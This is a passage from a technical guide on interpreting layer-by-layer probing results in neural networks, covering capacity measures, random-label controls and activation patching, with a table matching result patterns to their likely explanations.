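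Capacity above the floor doesn't show that a concept generalises. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures, some of which had random labels (*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*). Early in training, the capacity for the random labels stayed near its floor of 0.04 at every layer. Once the networks had memorised the labels, it rose sharply in the late layers. Capacity can therefore rise in the late layers even when no concept underlies the labels. An ordinary language model has never trained on a researcher's new labels, so this is mainly a risk with public benchmarks whose answers the model may have memorised.

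A fall in capacity is also ambiguous. If a later layer adds strong variation in 50 unrelated directions, a projection onto ten random dimensions mixes that variation with the concept, and the classes overlap. A probe in the full space can still separate them by ignoring the 50 directions. The drop that Chun and colleagues found might therefore reflect new information arriving as well as old information fading. Patching the earlier answer while its capacity is low would show whether the model can still use it.

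The choice of token can reverse the direction of the curve. In BERT, capacity for parts of speech rose with depth when the word was hidden and the model had to predict it, but fell with depth when the word was visible.

### What each pattern of results indicates

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The ordinary distance rises, but the cross-validated distance stays near zero | The noise grows with depth, and there is no evidence of the concept |
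| The cross-validated distance rises, but the standardised gap is flat | The activations get larger without the classes becoming easier to separate |
| The best layer is above 50% but below the threshold from the shuffled maxima | A lucky layer among many |
| The score is clearly above chance, but the interval for the peak covers half the network | The concept is readable over a wide range, and the peak layer means little |
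| Early layers catch up as the training set grows | The concept is present early and becomes easier to learn later |
| Early layers stay at chance with large training and test sets, and late layers are clearly better | The concept becomes linearly readable late |
| A probe reads the concept early, but patching there has no effect until later layers | The model has not yet put the concept into a form it uses, or it relies on another copy |
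| Patching changes the answer before a probe can read the concept | The model holds the concept in a form that a linear probe misses |
| A probe reads the concept late, but patching works only in earlier layers | The model has already used the information and leaves it in the stream |
| Capacity rises equally for real and shuffled labels | The rise has nothing to do with the concept |
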